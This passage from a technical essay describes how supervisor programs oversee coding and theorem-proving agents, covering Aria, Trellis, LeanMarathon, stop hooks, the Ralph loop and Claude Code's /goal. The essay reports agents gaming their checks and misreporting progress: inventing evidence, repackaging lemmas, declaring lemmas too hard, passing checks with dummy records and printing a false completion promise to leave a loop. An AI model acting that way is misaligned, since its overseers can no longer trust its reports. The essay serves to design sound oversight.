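The single command provides most of the protection against invented evidence, because with only the list of witnesses, an agent could copy an approved name into the form. A hash of the test files shows which tests existed, but not that anyone ran them. It also doesn't identify the code under test, so a supervisor that wants to link a passing result to one version of the code needs a hash of that code too. Gorinevski's defence assumes that the server and the test runner can be trusted. It is meant for agents that invent evidence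 to save time, and would not stop someone who controlled the server.

Nidus enforces the order of the checks in a similar way. An agent working on chip designs kept skipping the cheap preliminary checks, even though the written procedure required them, and going straight to a cloud process that cost $100 to $150 each time it failed. Gorinevski turned the procedure into a gate, so Nidus now rejects a delivery if the evidence for an earlier step is missing.

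### A second implementation, for proofs in Coq

Coq is a proof assistant with a small kernel like Lean's. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) presents Aria, a system that runs a coding agent in a loop around that kernel. The surrounding program, which the paper calls a harness, also does the supervisor's job.

Aria checks each edit before it reaches the file and blocks any that add `Admitted` (Coq's counterpart to Lean's `sorry`) or import new modules. When the agent finishes its turn, Aria compiles the file one proof step at a time. It also checks that the file still contains the target lemma with its original statement, since the file can compile without errors even if the lemma has been removed.

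If a step fails, Aria returns the line number, Coq's error message and the goal that was still open at that point. Kan and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", in which the agent uses the assumption P where it needs Q. The feedback identifies the wrong line and shows that Q is still unproved. Some proof commands run forever without producing an error, so Aria stops any step after 300 seconds and reports the timeout. The agent gets up to 30 retries for each lemma in the same conversation, so it can see its earlier attempts.

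Aria doesn't let the agent compile the project itself, because a badly formed build command can scatter old compiled files through the project, and these would spoil every later attempt until a person removed them. This rule prevents leftover files, whereas the general algorithm deals with them by making a clean copy.

Aria also has the equivalent of a checkpoint. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, another agent tries to rewrite it in a better style, and the kernel checks every rewrite. If the style is still not good enough after two rounds, Aria keeps the proof it already had.

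Kan and colleagues tested Aria mainly on Iris, a large Coq library for reasoning about programs that share memory. They deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas, and Aria, using Claude Opus 4.7, reproved them all in about 380 hours of model time. It proved 79.2% at the first attempt, and the hardest case took 28 retries. The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training, although Kan and colleagues report that every nontrivial new proof differs from the original. Aria also proved 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

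On another library, Aria proved all 318 lemmas, whereas earlier systems had proved barely one in eight. Those systems used other models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the harness. Aria's task was also easier than Trellis's in one respect, because experts had already written the lemma statements.

### Five levels of checking

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks the checks in these systems on a five-level ladder, from those that need no judgement to those that depend on it entirely.

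| Level | What decides | Examples from this section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic | An exact result, such as a program's exit code (the number it returns to show success or failure) | The 40 date tests, the Coq kernel |
| 2. Rule | A rule applied to the text, such as a style checker or a required format | The list of permitted files, Aria's ban on `Admitted` |
| 3. Field truth | What happens in real use, which is reliable but slow to arrive | MewDesign's check that a new version runs properly once installed |
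| 4. Model as judge | A model's opinion, guided by a list of criteria | A reviewing agent's opinion of a patch |
| 5. Human checkpoint | A person's approval | MewDesign's approval of one exact version |

Macedo lists exit codes at level 1 but "tests" at level 3, beside deployments and customer responses, so it is unclear where ordinary tests belong. The difference is probably speed. A suite that finishes in seconds and returns an exit code can run after every edit, which makes it level 1 in practice, while a test that takes all night belongs at level 3.

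Macedo also classified 50 loops from a public catalogue by their main check. Half relied on level 1 and another fifth on level 2, the two levels Macedo considers fit to run unattended. Eleven relied mainly on a model as judge, and one on a person. These figures come from one person's reading of the catalogue entries, so they describe how people design loops, not how well they work.

A supervisor can combine levels by requiring an edit to pass a gate and then a judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge this way never increases false acceptances, however bad the judge is, because the judge cannot accept an edit the gate has rejected. The judge can, however, reject good work.

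## How does Trellis apply the pattern to mathematical proofs?

Trellis, which Pegden presented in June 2026, takes a mathematics paper and produces its theorems and proofs in Lean. It uses gates and judges in the order just described, so an edit must pass exact checks before any model evaluates it.

Many mathematicians consider a proof rigorous if it would be routine to write out any part of it in more detail, and Trellis's design starts from this view. Published proofs skip many steps that Lean needs. Trellis therefore has its agents expand the written proof until each step is small enough to prove in Lean, and the Lean proof is developed alongside it.

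### A graph of paired statements

Trellis stores the work as a graph of nodes. Each node holds one definition or one theorem, written both in LaTeX, the language in which mathematicians typeset their papers, and in Lean. A theorem's node also has a written proof and, once an agent has found one, a Lean proof. Here is an invented pair of nodes, with a definition borrowed from one of Pegden's examples:

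```
Node 1, in words:  Let D = 3.
Node 1, in Lean:   def D : ℕ := 3

Node 2, in words:  If n is a whole number and n ≥ 3, then 2n < 2^n.
Node 2, in Lean:   theorem double_lt_power (n : ℕ) (h : D ≤ n) :
                       2 * n < 2 ^ n := by sorry
```

In the Lean version, `h` names the assumption that n is at least D, and `sorry` marks the missing proof. Node 2 uses node 1, and this dependency must appear both as an import in Lean and as a reference in the written text. The references cannot be circular.

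The pairing makes it easier to check whether the Lean version is faithful, because a reader can compare two short statements at a time instead of comparing a whole paper with thousands of lines of code.

A run has two phases. In the first, the agents record the main statements with their written proofs and can leave most of the Lean proofs for later. A person then approves the statements and definitions that determine what the results mean. In the second phase, the agents supply the Lean proofs, adding helper nodes as they need them.

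### Who may change what

| Part | Job | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Worker (agent) | Writes and edits nodes | The node files, within limits set for each cycle |
| Verifiers (agents) | Each judge one property of the work | Nothing |
| Reviewer (agent) | Settles undecided verdicts and chooses the next task | Nothing directly, but it can call for a return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Human | Approves the statements and definitions that fix the meaning of the results | Whether the run may go on to the proving phase |
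| Supervisor (program) | Runs the checks, enforces the verdicts, keeps the record | The files and their history |

In Trellis, the worker is the editing agent and the verifiers are judges. The supervisor is built around a state machine that Pegden calls the kernel, which is unrelated to Lean's kernel. The kernel is about 35,000 lines of code, and another 20,000 lines handle calling the agents and similar tasks. Pegden also wrote a 10,000-line specification of the process in TLA+, a language for specifying how a program may move from one state to another.

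That is a lot of code to trust, but a bug in it is more likely to waste a run than to produce a false theorem, because anyone can recompile the finished files with Lean alone.

The worker is the only agent that can write to the files, which are in a Git repository. Only the supervisor can write to the Git history, so a worker's bad draft can't damage a checkpoint. If the worker could also change the history, the supervisor might restore a version that nobody had accepted.

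### One cycle

A cycle begins with the reviewer's assignment, which specifies a node to work on, the kind of edit to make and the existing nodes that the worker may change. In the usual mode this list is empty, and the worker may only write the chosen node's Lean proof and add new helper nodes beneath it. A wider mode allows changes to listed nodes, including the statements of helpers added during the proving phase. Only the widest mode allows changes to statements that were in place when that phase began.

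The supervisor checks the assignment before starting the worker. For example, it rejects an assignment to repair a fault in a node that the worker has no permission to edit.

The worker then returns a single edit, which goes through the gates before any other agent sees it. The supervisor rejects the edit if it touches a node outside the permitted set. A *shape check* confirms that each changed node has one main Lean declaration with the right name, one written statement, and the same dependencies in both versions.

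Lean then does an *isolated rebuild*, compiling the changed nodes from scratch where the worker cannot interfere. The build assumes that the statements of imported nodes are true. If node 7 relies on node 2, the build checks only whether node 7 follows from node 2's statement, and node 2's proof is handled separately. This lets the agents prove nodes in any order. Once every node has passed, the whole argument holds, because no theorem can depend on itself through a chain of others.

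An *axiom check* then confirms that the proofs use only axioms from a short approved list and that no node marked as proved contains a hidden `sorry`.

If the edit changed any content, the verifiers now examine the nodes it affects, one question at a time:

- *Substantiveness*: does the paper really use this statement, at this strength, or does it merely restate another node? This question is aimed at the endless renaming in Pegden's early experiments.
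- *Correspondence*: does the Lean statement capture the full meaning of the written one?
- *Soundness*: can a reader check the written proof line by line, using only the statements it cites? Trellis skips this question for a new node that arrives with a complete Lean proof.

A separate verifier compares the target theorems with the paper.

Trellis discards an edit that fails a gate, but it can keep one that a verifier objects to. The node then becomes a "blocker", and the run can't leave the first phase or finish while any blocker remains. This allows a worker to improve a definition in one cycle and repair the nodes that relied on the old one over the next few. If the repairs fail, the reviewer can have the supervisor rewind the files to the last checkpoint without blockers.

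At the end of each cycle, the reviewer rules on any node the verifiers left undecided and chooses the next task, but it cannot overrule a verdict they have settled. The supervisor then saves a checkpoint.

Not every cycle takes this full route. The supervisor's response depends on what the worker returned:

| Worker's outcome | Meaning | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with changes | The edit passed the gates and altered some content | Apply it and call the verifiers |
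| Valid, no changes | Nothing needs a new verdict | Skip the verifiers and go to the reviewer |
| Invalid | The edit failed a gate | Discard it and retry, then go to the reviewer if the retries run out |
| Stuck | The worker cannot proceed with the permissions it has | Roll back, then retry or go to the reviewer |
| Needs restructuring | The worker reports that the argument is divided up wrongly | Roll back and go to the reviewer without a retry |

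The last two outcomes let a worker give up without pretending to have succeeded, but agents can abuse this option, so reports of being stuck also need checking. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, also built on a graph of paired statements. An early version let workers declare a lemma too hard once its estimated proof passed a fixed number of lines, and workers began returning lemmas with complaints such as "exceeds 1000 physical lines". The later version accepts such a report only if it names a concrete defect, such as a counterexample, and none of the 16 reports in its run on the same paper mentioned length. In Trellis, the reviewer has to judge whether a worker that reports being stuck needs wider permissions or a different task.

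Trellis makes only one agent call at a time, so the files can't change while a verifier is reading them. LeanMarathon runs many workers at once and gives each its own region of the file. Across three runs, Zhang, Sun and colleagues merged edits from 135 workers, up to 16 in one round, without a conflict.

### One checker, two clients

A separate program, the checker, does the rebuild and the axiom check. It belongs to the supervisor and runs throughout. The agents can send it requests but can't access its internals. It copies the worker's edited nodes into the supervisor's copy of the project and always compiles that copy, so the worker can't point it at another folder where the build would succeed.

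The worker may call the checker for trial checks any number of times during its turn. When the worker submits its edit, the supervisor calls the same checker for the binding check.

Pegden allows the trial checks because, if the worker tested its proofs in its own environment, a small difference in versions or settings could cause the supervisor to reject good work, and the whole cycle would be lost. With a shared checker, the worker can run the same test that determines whether its proofs are accepted. Aria's agent, by contrast, has no trial checks.

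A trial pass doesn't guarantee that the verifiers will accept the work, because the checker can't predict their objections. The checker reports facts about the build, and the supervisor decides what to do with them. For instance, the checker lists the axioms a proof uses, and the supervisor compares that list with the approved one.

### Fingerprints

A supervisor could keep its verdicts current by hashing all the files together, as in the date example, but then every edit would cancel every verdict. That is acceptable when the check is a test suite that takes seconds, but in Trellis each verdict requires a model call, and a finished graph can have well over a hundred nodes.

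Trellis therefore stores each approval with a fingerprint, a hash of only the material that the verifier had to consider:

| Material | Substantiveness | Correspondence | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node's written statement | yes | yes | yes |
| The node's written proof | | | yes |
| The node's Lean statement or definition | | yes | |
| Lean statements and definitions it depends on | | yes | |
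| Written definitions it imports | | yes | |
| Written statements it cites | | | yes |
| Lean proofs | | | |

After each edit the supervisor recomputes the fingerprints. Where one no longer matches, it reopens that question for that node.

Suppose a worker changes the Lean definition in node 1 from `D := 3` to `D := 4`. Node 2's Lean statement now covers only numbers from 4 upwards, even though nobody edited it, while its written version still states the result from 3. Lean would not report an error, because the weaker theorem is also true. The fingerprint changes, however, because the theorem's statement mentions D and the hash therefore includes D's value. The supervisor then reopens correspondence for both nodes and for any other node whose statement depends on D, directly or indirectly.

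Now suppose the worker replaces a forty-line Lean proof of node 2 with a two-line one. The checker has to build the new proof, but no verifier needs to look at the node again, because the theorem still means the same thing and the nodes that use it can rely on any proof Lean accepts. No fingerprint includes a Lean proof, so none changes. For the same reason, a lemma used only inside the proof of node 2 doesn't affect node 2's correspondence fingerprint.

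To compute the Lean part of a fingerprint, the supervisor starts from the node's statement and recursively follows every term to its definition. It stops when it reaches Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics in Lean. Trellis fixes the library's version for the run and treats everything in it as given. The supervisor ignores differences that cannot matter, such as the name of a variable inside a formula.

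Koch advised repeating more checks whenever it is unclear what a result depends on. In Lean, it is possible to determine exactly what a statement depends on, so Trellis can repeat only the checks affected by a change. Dependencies are harder to identify in ordinary software, because a test may depend on a clock, a network or a setting that isn't recorded in any file.

The fingerprint for substantiveness covers less than those for the other questions. It includes only the node's own written statement, so an edit elsewhere never reopens the question. A later change could therefore make a node redundant without anyone noticing. Pegden found that rechecking seemed unnecessary in practice, and the worst result would be some wasted work.

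### When the paper is wrong

The substantiveness question makes the agents follow the paper closely, which is a problem if the paper contains a mistake. A worker in LeanMarathon found one in a paper about irrational sums. The published proof assumed a lower bound for every term in a certain range, but in the case under discussion one of those terms could fall below it. Another agent repaired the argument by weakening an earlier lemma.

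Trellis would require a formal record of such a repair. The worker writes a file that describes the departure, names the nodes it affects and explains how the argument gets back to what the paper proves. The affected nodes can't pass the substantiveness check until a separate verifier authorizes the departure. The file also has a fingerprint, so the worker can't get approval for a small change and later rewrite the file to cover a bigger one.

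Without these files, one verifier might accept a correction and another might reject it a few cycles later for departing from the paper. The worker could then go back and forth between the two versions.

### What a person has to approve

The supervisor uses the same walk that computes fingerprints to determine how much a person has to read. It starts from the target theorems and collects every definition that their statements depend on. Pegden calls this collection the semantic closure. If node 2 were the only target, a person would have to approve node 2 and the definition of D. Even if the proof used fifty lemmas, none of them would be in the closure.

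In the run on Bradač's paper, described below, the closure consisted of four definitions. These and the five target theorems make up nine of the 156 nodes. Editing any of the other 147 can't change what the targets mean.

The person approves these nodes together before the proving phase starts. If an accepted edit later changes any of them, its fingerprint changes and the supervisor requires approval again. Neither the reviewer nor the worker can bypass this requirement.

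So the result depends on Lean to check that the proofs support the statements, and on a person to read the closure and establish that the statements are the right ones. Pegden relies on the agents only to make progress. If all the verifiers were careless, the run might waste days on useless lemmas, but it couldn't finish with a false proof or an unapproved target.

A failed run of LeanMarathon shows why bad intermediate work is less dangerous than it sounds. The system was trying to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which needs advanced number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. An agent used a dummy record to represent a number field central to the proof and filled in a key step with placeholder values. The dummy record and placeholders passed every check. But the later geometric steps needed properties of a real number field that the dummy lacked, so the run stalled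 before reaching the target.

It is harder to ensure that a person reads the nodes correctly, even when there are only nine. A reader may assume that a familiar symbol has its usual meaning, but in Mathlib it sometimes doesn't. For example, Mathlib defines the sum of an infinite series of real numbers as 0 if the series does not converge. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report a Lean theorem that put an upper bound on such a sum. As first written, the theorem held even for a divergent series, because 0 is below the bound. Their agents noticed this and added the condition that the series converges. Trellis's closure would show a human reader the name of Mathlib's sum but not this convention, because the walk does not continue into Mathlib.

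Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if they never write a proof in Lean. Their group practised with a game in which a model translated a theorem into Lean twice, once with a subtle error that the players had to find.

### The run on Bradač's paper

The main test of Trellis was a new paper on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number r(s, k) is the smallest group size that guarantees either s people who all know each other or k people who are all strangers to each other. Mathematicians know very few of these numbers exactly, so they study how fast r(s, k) grows when s stays fixed and k increases.

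For s = 10, mathematicians have known since 1935 that the Ramsey number grows no faster than about k⁹, but until 2026 the best lower bound was about k^5.5. The first version of *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers* (Bradač, 2026) raised the lower bound to about k⁸. In general, it raised the exponent from (s + 1)/2 to s − 2, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Trellis formalized that first version from start to finish in 140 cycles over about two days, or some 20 minutes per cycle. The result has 156 nodes and 12,854 lines of Lean. Its written statements and proofs total 15,196 words, compared with about 3,700 in Bradač's paper, excluding the paper's introduction and references.

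Much of that growth came from breaking down steps that the paper treats briefly. The worker could not prove the main theorem in one go, so it added helper nodes for the properties of the underlying graph, for a bound on its eigenvalues and for the comparison of sizes when k is large. The largest group of new nodes, about two dozen, is for counting the sets of vertices with no edges between them, the technical core of the argument. The longest chain of imports runs 17 steps from a basic definition to a target theorem.

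The verifiers passed most of what they saw:

| Question | Passed, stating phase | Passed, proving phase | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiveness | 14 of 17 | 113 of 117 | 94.8% |
| Correspondence | 15 of 20 | 109 of 113 | 93.2% |
| Soundness | 19 of 21 | 4 of 4 | 92.0% |
| Total | 48 of 58 | 226 of 234 | 93.8% |

Most of the 18 verdicts that were not passes came in the first phase, which is the right time to catch a bad statement because no one has started proving it. Soundness came up only four times in the second phase because most new nodes arrived with finished Lean proofs. The pass rate doesn't measure how good the verifiers were, since a high rate could come from either a lenient verifier or an excellent worker. To measure that, someone would have to plant faulty nodes and count how many the verifiers caught.

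The current version of Bradač's *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers* proves the exponent s − 1, which matches the 1935 upper bound apart from logarithmic factors. Bradač credits an internal OpenAI model with the improvement. The Trellis files correctly prove the earlier version's exponent, s − 2, but they don't verify the paper's current main theorem.

Pegden's other formalization is of *Improving R(3, k) in just two bites* (Hefty, Horn and colleagues, 2025), which raised the constant in the best lower bound for r(3, k) from 1/3 to 1/2. It is weaker evidence for the workflow because Trellis did only part of the work, and a person then finished it by directing Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Bradač run is therefore the automatic process's only complete success.

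### Which parts made the difference

Nobody has published an ablation of Trellis, an experiment that removes one component at a time and measures what changes. The Bradač run shows that the design can work, but not whether the run needed the substantiveness question, the shared checker or the limits on each edit, or whether the same models would have succeeded with a much simpler workflow.

Trellis's graph would be hard to test this way, because removing it would leave a different system that proves each goal in isolation. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) gives the same reason for reporting no version of its system, CoCo-Prover, without a graph. CoCo-Prover's scheduler uses the graph to find goals that are ready to prove, and its recovery procedure uses it to decide how far to go back. Trellis's verifiers would be easier to test, since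 an experimenter could switch them off one by one while keeping everything else.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues come closer to an ablation. An earlier version of LeanMarathon worked on the paper about irrational sums for roughly twelve days and proved none of the four target theorems. The final version proved all four in about three days. It had the stricter rule for giving up, and it let the agent that repairs the graph read the original paper. In the earlier version, that agent saw only the graph and kept inventing machinery that the paper did not contain. Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that both changes were necessary, but they made them together and compared only one run of each version, so either change alone might have been enough. They didn't vary the gate.

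More recent work suggests that such projects may now need less of the supervisor. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes formalizing a 145-page paper in about 36 hours and a well-known theorem on the equations of fluid flow in about 48. A language model coordinated these projects, following written instructions and directing up to twelve other agents. Most of those agents were cheap models, and stronger ones corrected their mistakes. Liehr and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the special workflows they had needed in February and March were now "largely unnecessary".

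These reports show that a long formalization can now succeed without a program coordinating the agents. However, they don't compare the same paper and models with and without a supervisor, and the models improved a great deal between spring and autumn.

The theorem statements are still protected. Armstrong has the most important ones written in Lean early and frozen so that the agents can't alter them. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture* (2026) describes a workflow that is looser than Trellis and descends from the "Ralph Wiggum" loop. In it, one agent builds and another reviews. This workflow also checks that the theorem statements haven't changed, and the human authors remain responsible for what the statements mean.

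## Who or what should decide that a run is over?

A run can end in four ways, and only the first should lead to acceptance of the work. *Verified success* means that the binding check passes on the current files. *Exhausted budget* means that the run has used all the attempts, time or money it was allowed. *Lack of progress* means that the agent is still working but is getting no closer to the goal. *Abstention* means that the system reports that it did not succeed and gives a reason, such as contradictory requirements.

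| Ending | What the supervisor must measure | What happens to the files |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | The result of the binding check and the hash of the files it tested | They become the new checkpoint |
| Exhausted budget | Attempts, time and money used so far | The last checkpoint stays in force |
| Lack of progress | How long it has been since a trustworthy measure of progress last improved | The last checkpoint stays in force, or the supervisor returns to an older one |
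| Abstention | Which check or requirement stands in the way, and the evidence for that | The last checkpoint stays in force |

An exhausted budget shows only that the agent didn't succeed in the allowed number of tries. Stopping there counts as an abstention if the supervisor also reports what kept failing, as in Afoud and Wu's design.

### From an endless loop to a promise

The "Ralph Wiggum" method began with no stopping rule at all. The developer Geoffrey Huntley introduced it in July 2025 in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, and its core is one line:

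```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line sends a prompt to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish and sends the same prompt again, forever. Each pass starts with an empty context and should complete one item from a to-do list. Huntley relies on tests and type checkers to reject bad code, but the agent runs them only because the prompt tells it to.

A person therefore has to decide when to stop. Huntley watches the output, often throws the to-do list away, and sometimes wakes up to code that doesn't compile. He then has to choose between resetting the project and writing new prompts to rescue it. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) describes what Huntley calls "overbaking", in which a loop left running too long produces odd results such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

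In December 2025, Anthropic released a Claude Code plugin that added stopping conditions to the loop. The user supplies a prompt and a "completion promise", a phrase such as "DONE". According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page, the loop continues until Claude outputs that phrase or reaches an iteration limit.

The plugin works through a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent finishes responding. A Chinese-language walkthrough by osisdie, *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, prints the code, which amounts to this:

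```
if this session has no active loop: let the agent stop
if the iteration limit is set and reached: let the agent stop
phrase = the text the agent marked as its promise in its last message
if phrase equals the stored promise: let the agent stop
otherwise: add 1 to the count and send the original prompt again
```

In one of osisdie's examples, the agent has to repair failing tests, and the promise is "ALL TESTS PASS". The script compares the agent's promise with the stored phrase but runs no tests, so the loop would also end if the agent printed the phrase while tests were failing. The promise is a completion claim in a fixed format, so the agent still decides when the work is done.

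Only the plugin's instructions discourage false promises. *Ralph Loop Command* (remorses, 2026), a copy of the command file, allows the agent to print the phrase only when it is "completely and unequivocally TRUE" and forbids using it to escape the loop, even when the agent is stuck. According to a copy of the plugin's README on GitCode, iterations are unlimited by default and a single phrase cannot distinguish "SUCCESS" from "BLOCKED".

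Together, these rules reward dishonesty. If a task is impossible and the user has set no limit, an honest agent keeps working until somebody intervenes, while a dishonest one can leave at once by lying. The README recommends always setting a limit and telling the agent to write down what is blocking it after, say, 15 iterations. A forum post, *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, objects to the lack of an honest exit partly for the model's sake. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was happy to redesign the plugin to give the agent more freedom.

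### Stop hooks that run tests

A stop hook can also run the tests itself, so the agent can't end its turn just by claiming success. In Anthropic's hooks guide, exit code 0 from the hook's script lets the agent stop, while code 2 makes it continue and passes the script's error message back to it.

Any other exit code normally lets the agent stop and shows the user an error. Pytest and many other test tools return 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only ran pytest would let the agent stop with broken code. The script has to turn the 1 into a 2. A hook that cannot start also lets the agent stop. Osisdie first noticed the Ralph script because it lacked permission to run, which produced an error after every response but never blocked the session. A supervisor should instead accept work only if the check ran and passed.

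Claude Code also overrides a stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row with no tool call from the agent in between. Without this cap, a faulty hook could keep a turn going forever, as happened in earlier versions. The cap does not take effect if the agent edits a file after every rejection, even if the edits are pointless.

The hooks guide recommends that a script let the agent stop if an earlier block has already made it continue, so that the run doesn't reach the cap. A hook written this way enforces its tests only once, so the agent can fail them, do a little more work, fail them again and stop. Zhang and colleagues' completion prompts also let the agent stop on its second attempt.

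These ways of ending a run are reasonable, since a run must be able to end without success. The danger is that the supervisor treats the end of a turn as acceptance. The supervisor still has to run the binding check before it saves anything, whatever made the agent stop.

### A second model as the judge

Claude Code's `/goal` command, which Inventive HQ dates to May 2026, has a separate model decide whether a run is over. The user enters a condition, such as all tests in a folder passing. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, by default a version of Haiku. The model returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent continues with that reason as guidance.

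This evaluator takes no part in the work, but it depends on the agent for evidence because it doesn't run commands or read files. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that can be checked from Claude's own output. If the agent edits a file after the tests pass, the evaluator has to detect that the test result is out of date, whereas a supervisor that compares hashes would detect this automatically.

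The hooks guide also describes an agent-based hook, which can read files and run commands for up to 50 turns before it gives a verdict. This lets it gather the missing evidence itself, but the feature is experimental and cannot return an "impossible" verdict. If a test can settle whether the run is over, a script costs less and is more predictable.

Under `/goal`, a user can limit the number of turns by adding "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached 20. If the user closes the session and resumes it later, Claude Code restores the goal but resets its turn count, timer and token count. A similar command from Nous Research has a separate 20-turn limit and displays the count during the run. A supervisor should also keep its own count of turns and store it where a restart won't erase it.

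Some interruptions have nothing to do with the quality of the work and should not count as failed attempts. If a server is overloaded, Claude Code retries up to three times before pausing the goal, and at a usage limit it pauses without retrying. It clears the goal only for errors that the user has to fix, such as running out of credit. It also postpones the evaluation while a background command is running, so that a slow build isn't mistaken for a stalled agent.

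OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a command with the same name. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends it for tasks with a "verifiable stopping condition", which is similar to Anthropic's advice. But VentureBeat reported that OpenAI lets the working model decide when it has finished, unless users add an evaluator. The same condition can therefore give a weaker guarantee in Codex than in Anthropic's product.

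### What happened without a way to stop

Afoud and Wu's pilot study shows how badly a weak model can behave when nothing else ends its run. The agent answered questions that required it to find and connect four facts, mostly among irrelevant paragraphs. Every version used the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Afoud and Wu compared five configurations over 47 executions:

| Configuration | Executions | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
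|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates and guards, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates, guards and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, guards, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two unverified versions each answered 0 of 10 questions. In half of their runs, they reached a 12-step limit without using the command that submits an answer. Afoud and Wu removed the limit for the other half, and each of those runs kept calling the same tool until the model's provider cut it off. The verified version without a planner answered 8 questions and abstained on the other 2. No version submitted a wrong answer.

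The ten questions were five questions asked twice. The model's settings made its output repeatable, and the verified version's second round was identical to its first, so its result amounts to four questions out of five.

The pilot also does not show that the gates caused the difference, because the guard against repeated actions could plausibly have prevented the endless repetition by itself. The verified version could also retry after a rejection. It used as many as 21 steps on one question, although its average of 11.8 was slightly below the unverified agents' limit.

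Endless repetition may mainly affect small models. In a few informal runs with larger models, the unverified agents stopped by themselves but sometimes gave a fluent wrong answer. For those agents, the supervisor would need to check the answer itself as well as guard against repetition.

### How to measure progress

A budget will eventually end a run that is making no progress, but the run may waste days first. To notice sooner, a supervisor needs a measure that improves only when the work advances. The early experiments behind Trellis showed that counts of lines and `sorry` placeholders don't meet this requirement. The number of nodes in the graph doesn't either, since every new helper adds one.

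Pegden's solution is to count milestones from a list that the agents can't extend. Only nodes that exist when the proving phase begins can become milestones, so a worker can't raise the count by adding helper nodes for easy lemmas and proving them. The run on Bradač's paper had 20 milestones.

A milestone counts as closed only when Lean has accepted its proof and the proofs of all the helpers beneath it. The supervisor follows the chain of helpers down and stops at any other milestone, which it counts separately.

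Suppose theorem T depends on a helper H. Lean may accept a proof of T that assumes H, but T stays open until H has a proof too. If the worker then proves H from another unproved helper, H′, T is still open. The endless repackaging in Pegden's early experiment would not have raised this count.

The supervisor tracks how many checkpoints have passed since the count last rose. If that number exceeds a threshold, an audit replaces the reviewer's next turn. A separate agent, which cannot edit the files, studies the part of the proof where work has stalled and writes a recovery plan for the reviewer. It can also call for a return to an earlier checkpoint.

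Another rule applies when an edit reopens a milestone that was already closed. The supervisor keeps a record of every milestone that has been closed, and if one is reopened, the reviewer cannot move on to a new milestone until a worker has repaired the damage. If the repair takes too long, the supervisor can restore the files to their state when work on the current milestone began. This may discard some good work, but it stops the agents from endlessly adding repairs to a change that was a mistake.

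In the run on Bradač's paper, the count rose from 0 to 20 without ever falling. Its one long pause, from cycle 80 to cycle 101, triggered an audit. The audit gave the reviewer concrete advice, the count began to rise again, and the run finished at cycle 140. One pause in one run can't establish that the advice helped. But a rule telling the supervisor to give up after 15 cycles without a new milestone would have ended a run that went on to succeed. It is therefore better to investigate a stall than to stop immediately.

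Useful work can happen during a long pause because the count doesn't include half-finished milestones. Pegden also tracks a finer measure, the number of words in written proofs that do not yet have a Lean proof. It peaked at 6,136 and ended at zero. This number can rise even when work is progressing, because a worker has spelled out a difficult step in more detail, so it is more useful for estimating the remaining work than for detecting a stall.

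A supervisor for ordinary software could do something similar by fixing a list of tests at the start and counting how many pass, ignoring any tests the agent adds later. In the earlier date example, the count went from 37 to 38 to 40. The method works less well when a task has only one failing test, because the count cannot rise until the work is finished.

Repeated errors are another useful sign that a run should end. Afoud and Wu propose, but have not yet built, a record of rejections sorted by component and cause, which would let the controlling program detect when the same check has rejected the same fault twice. A rule that ends the run on repeated errors would need to allow some repeats, since an agent may fix one of several causes and still get the same message.

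### How to set the limits

A limit on attempts should be high enough for tasks that are difficult but possible. Aria's limit of 30 retries was only just enough for its hardest lemma, which took 28. A limit of 10 would have covered most of the library but not that lemma.

A simple model shows why each further attempt is usually worth less than the one before. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible, and that on any other task each attempt has a 20% chance of passing. After *n* failures, the probability that the task is impossible is

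```
P(impossible | n failures) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^n)
```

The first attempt at an unknown task has an 18% chance of passing. After 10 failures, the probability that the task is impossible rises from 10% to 51%, and the next attempt's chance of passing falls to about 10%. After 20 failures, they are 91% and about 2%. The supervisor should stop when the chance that the next attempt passes, multiplied by the value of finishing the task, is less than the cost of the attempt.

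These percentages are invented, and real attempts are not independent. An agent will do better than predicted if it learns from each error message, and worse if it repeats its mistakes. A team with records of past runs could use its own percentages instead.

Dividing a budget into small shares can also make an easy task fail. When Afoud and Wu's planner split a question into four parts, each part received 3 of the 12 steps. That was just enough to search, read a paragraph and answer, but not to search again if the first search found nothing useful. Only 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs that didn't follow one. Mistakes in early parts also carried over into later ones, so the short budgets were only part of the reason. A shared reserve would let difficult parts use steps left over from easy ones.

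### When the check can never pass

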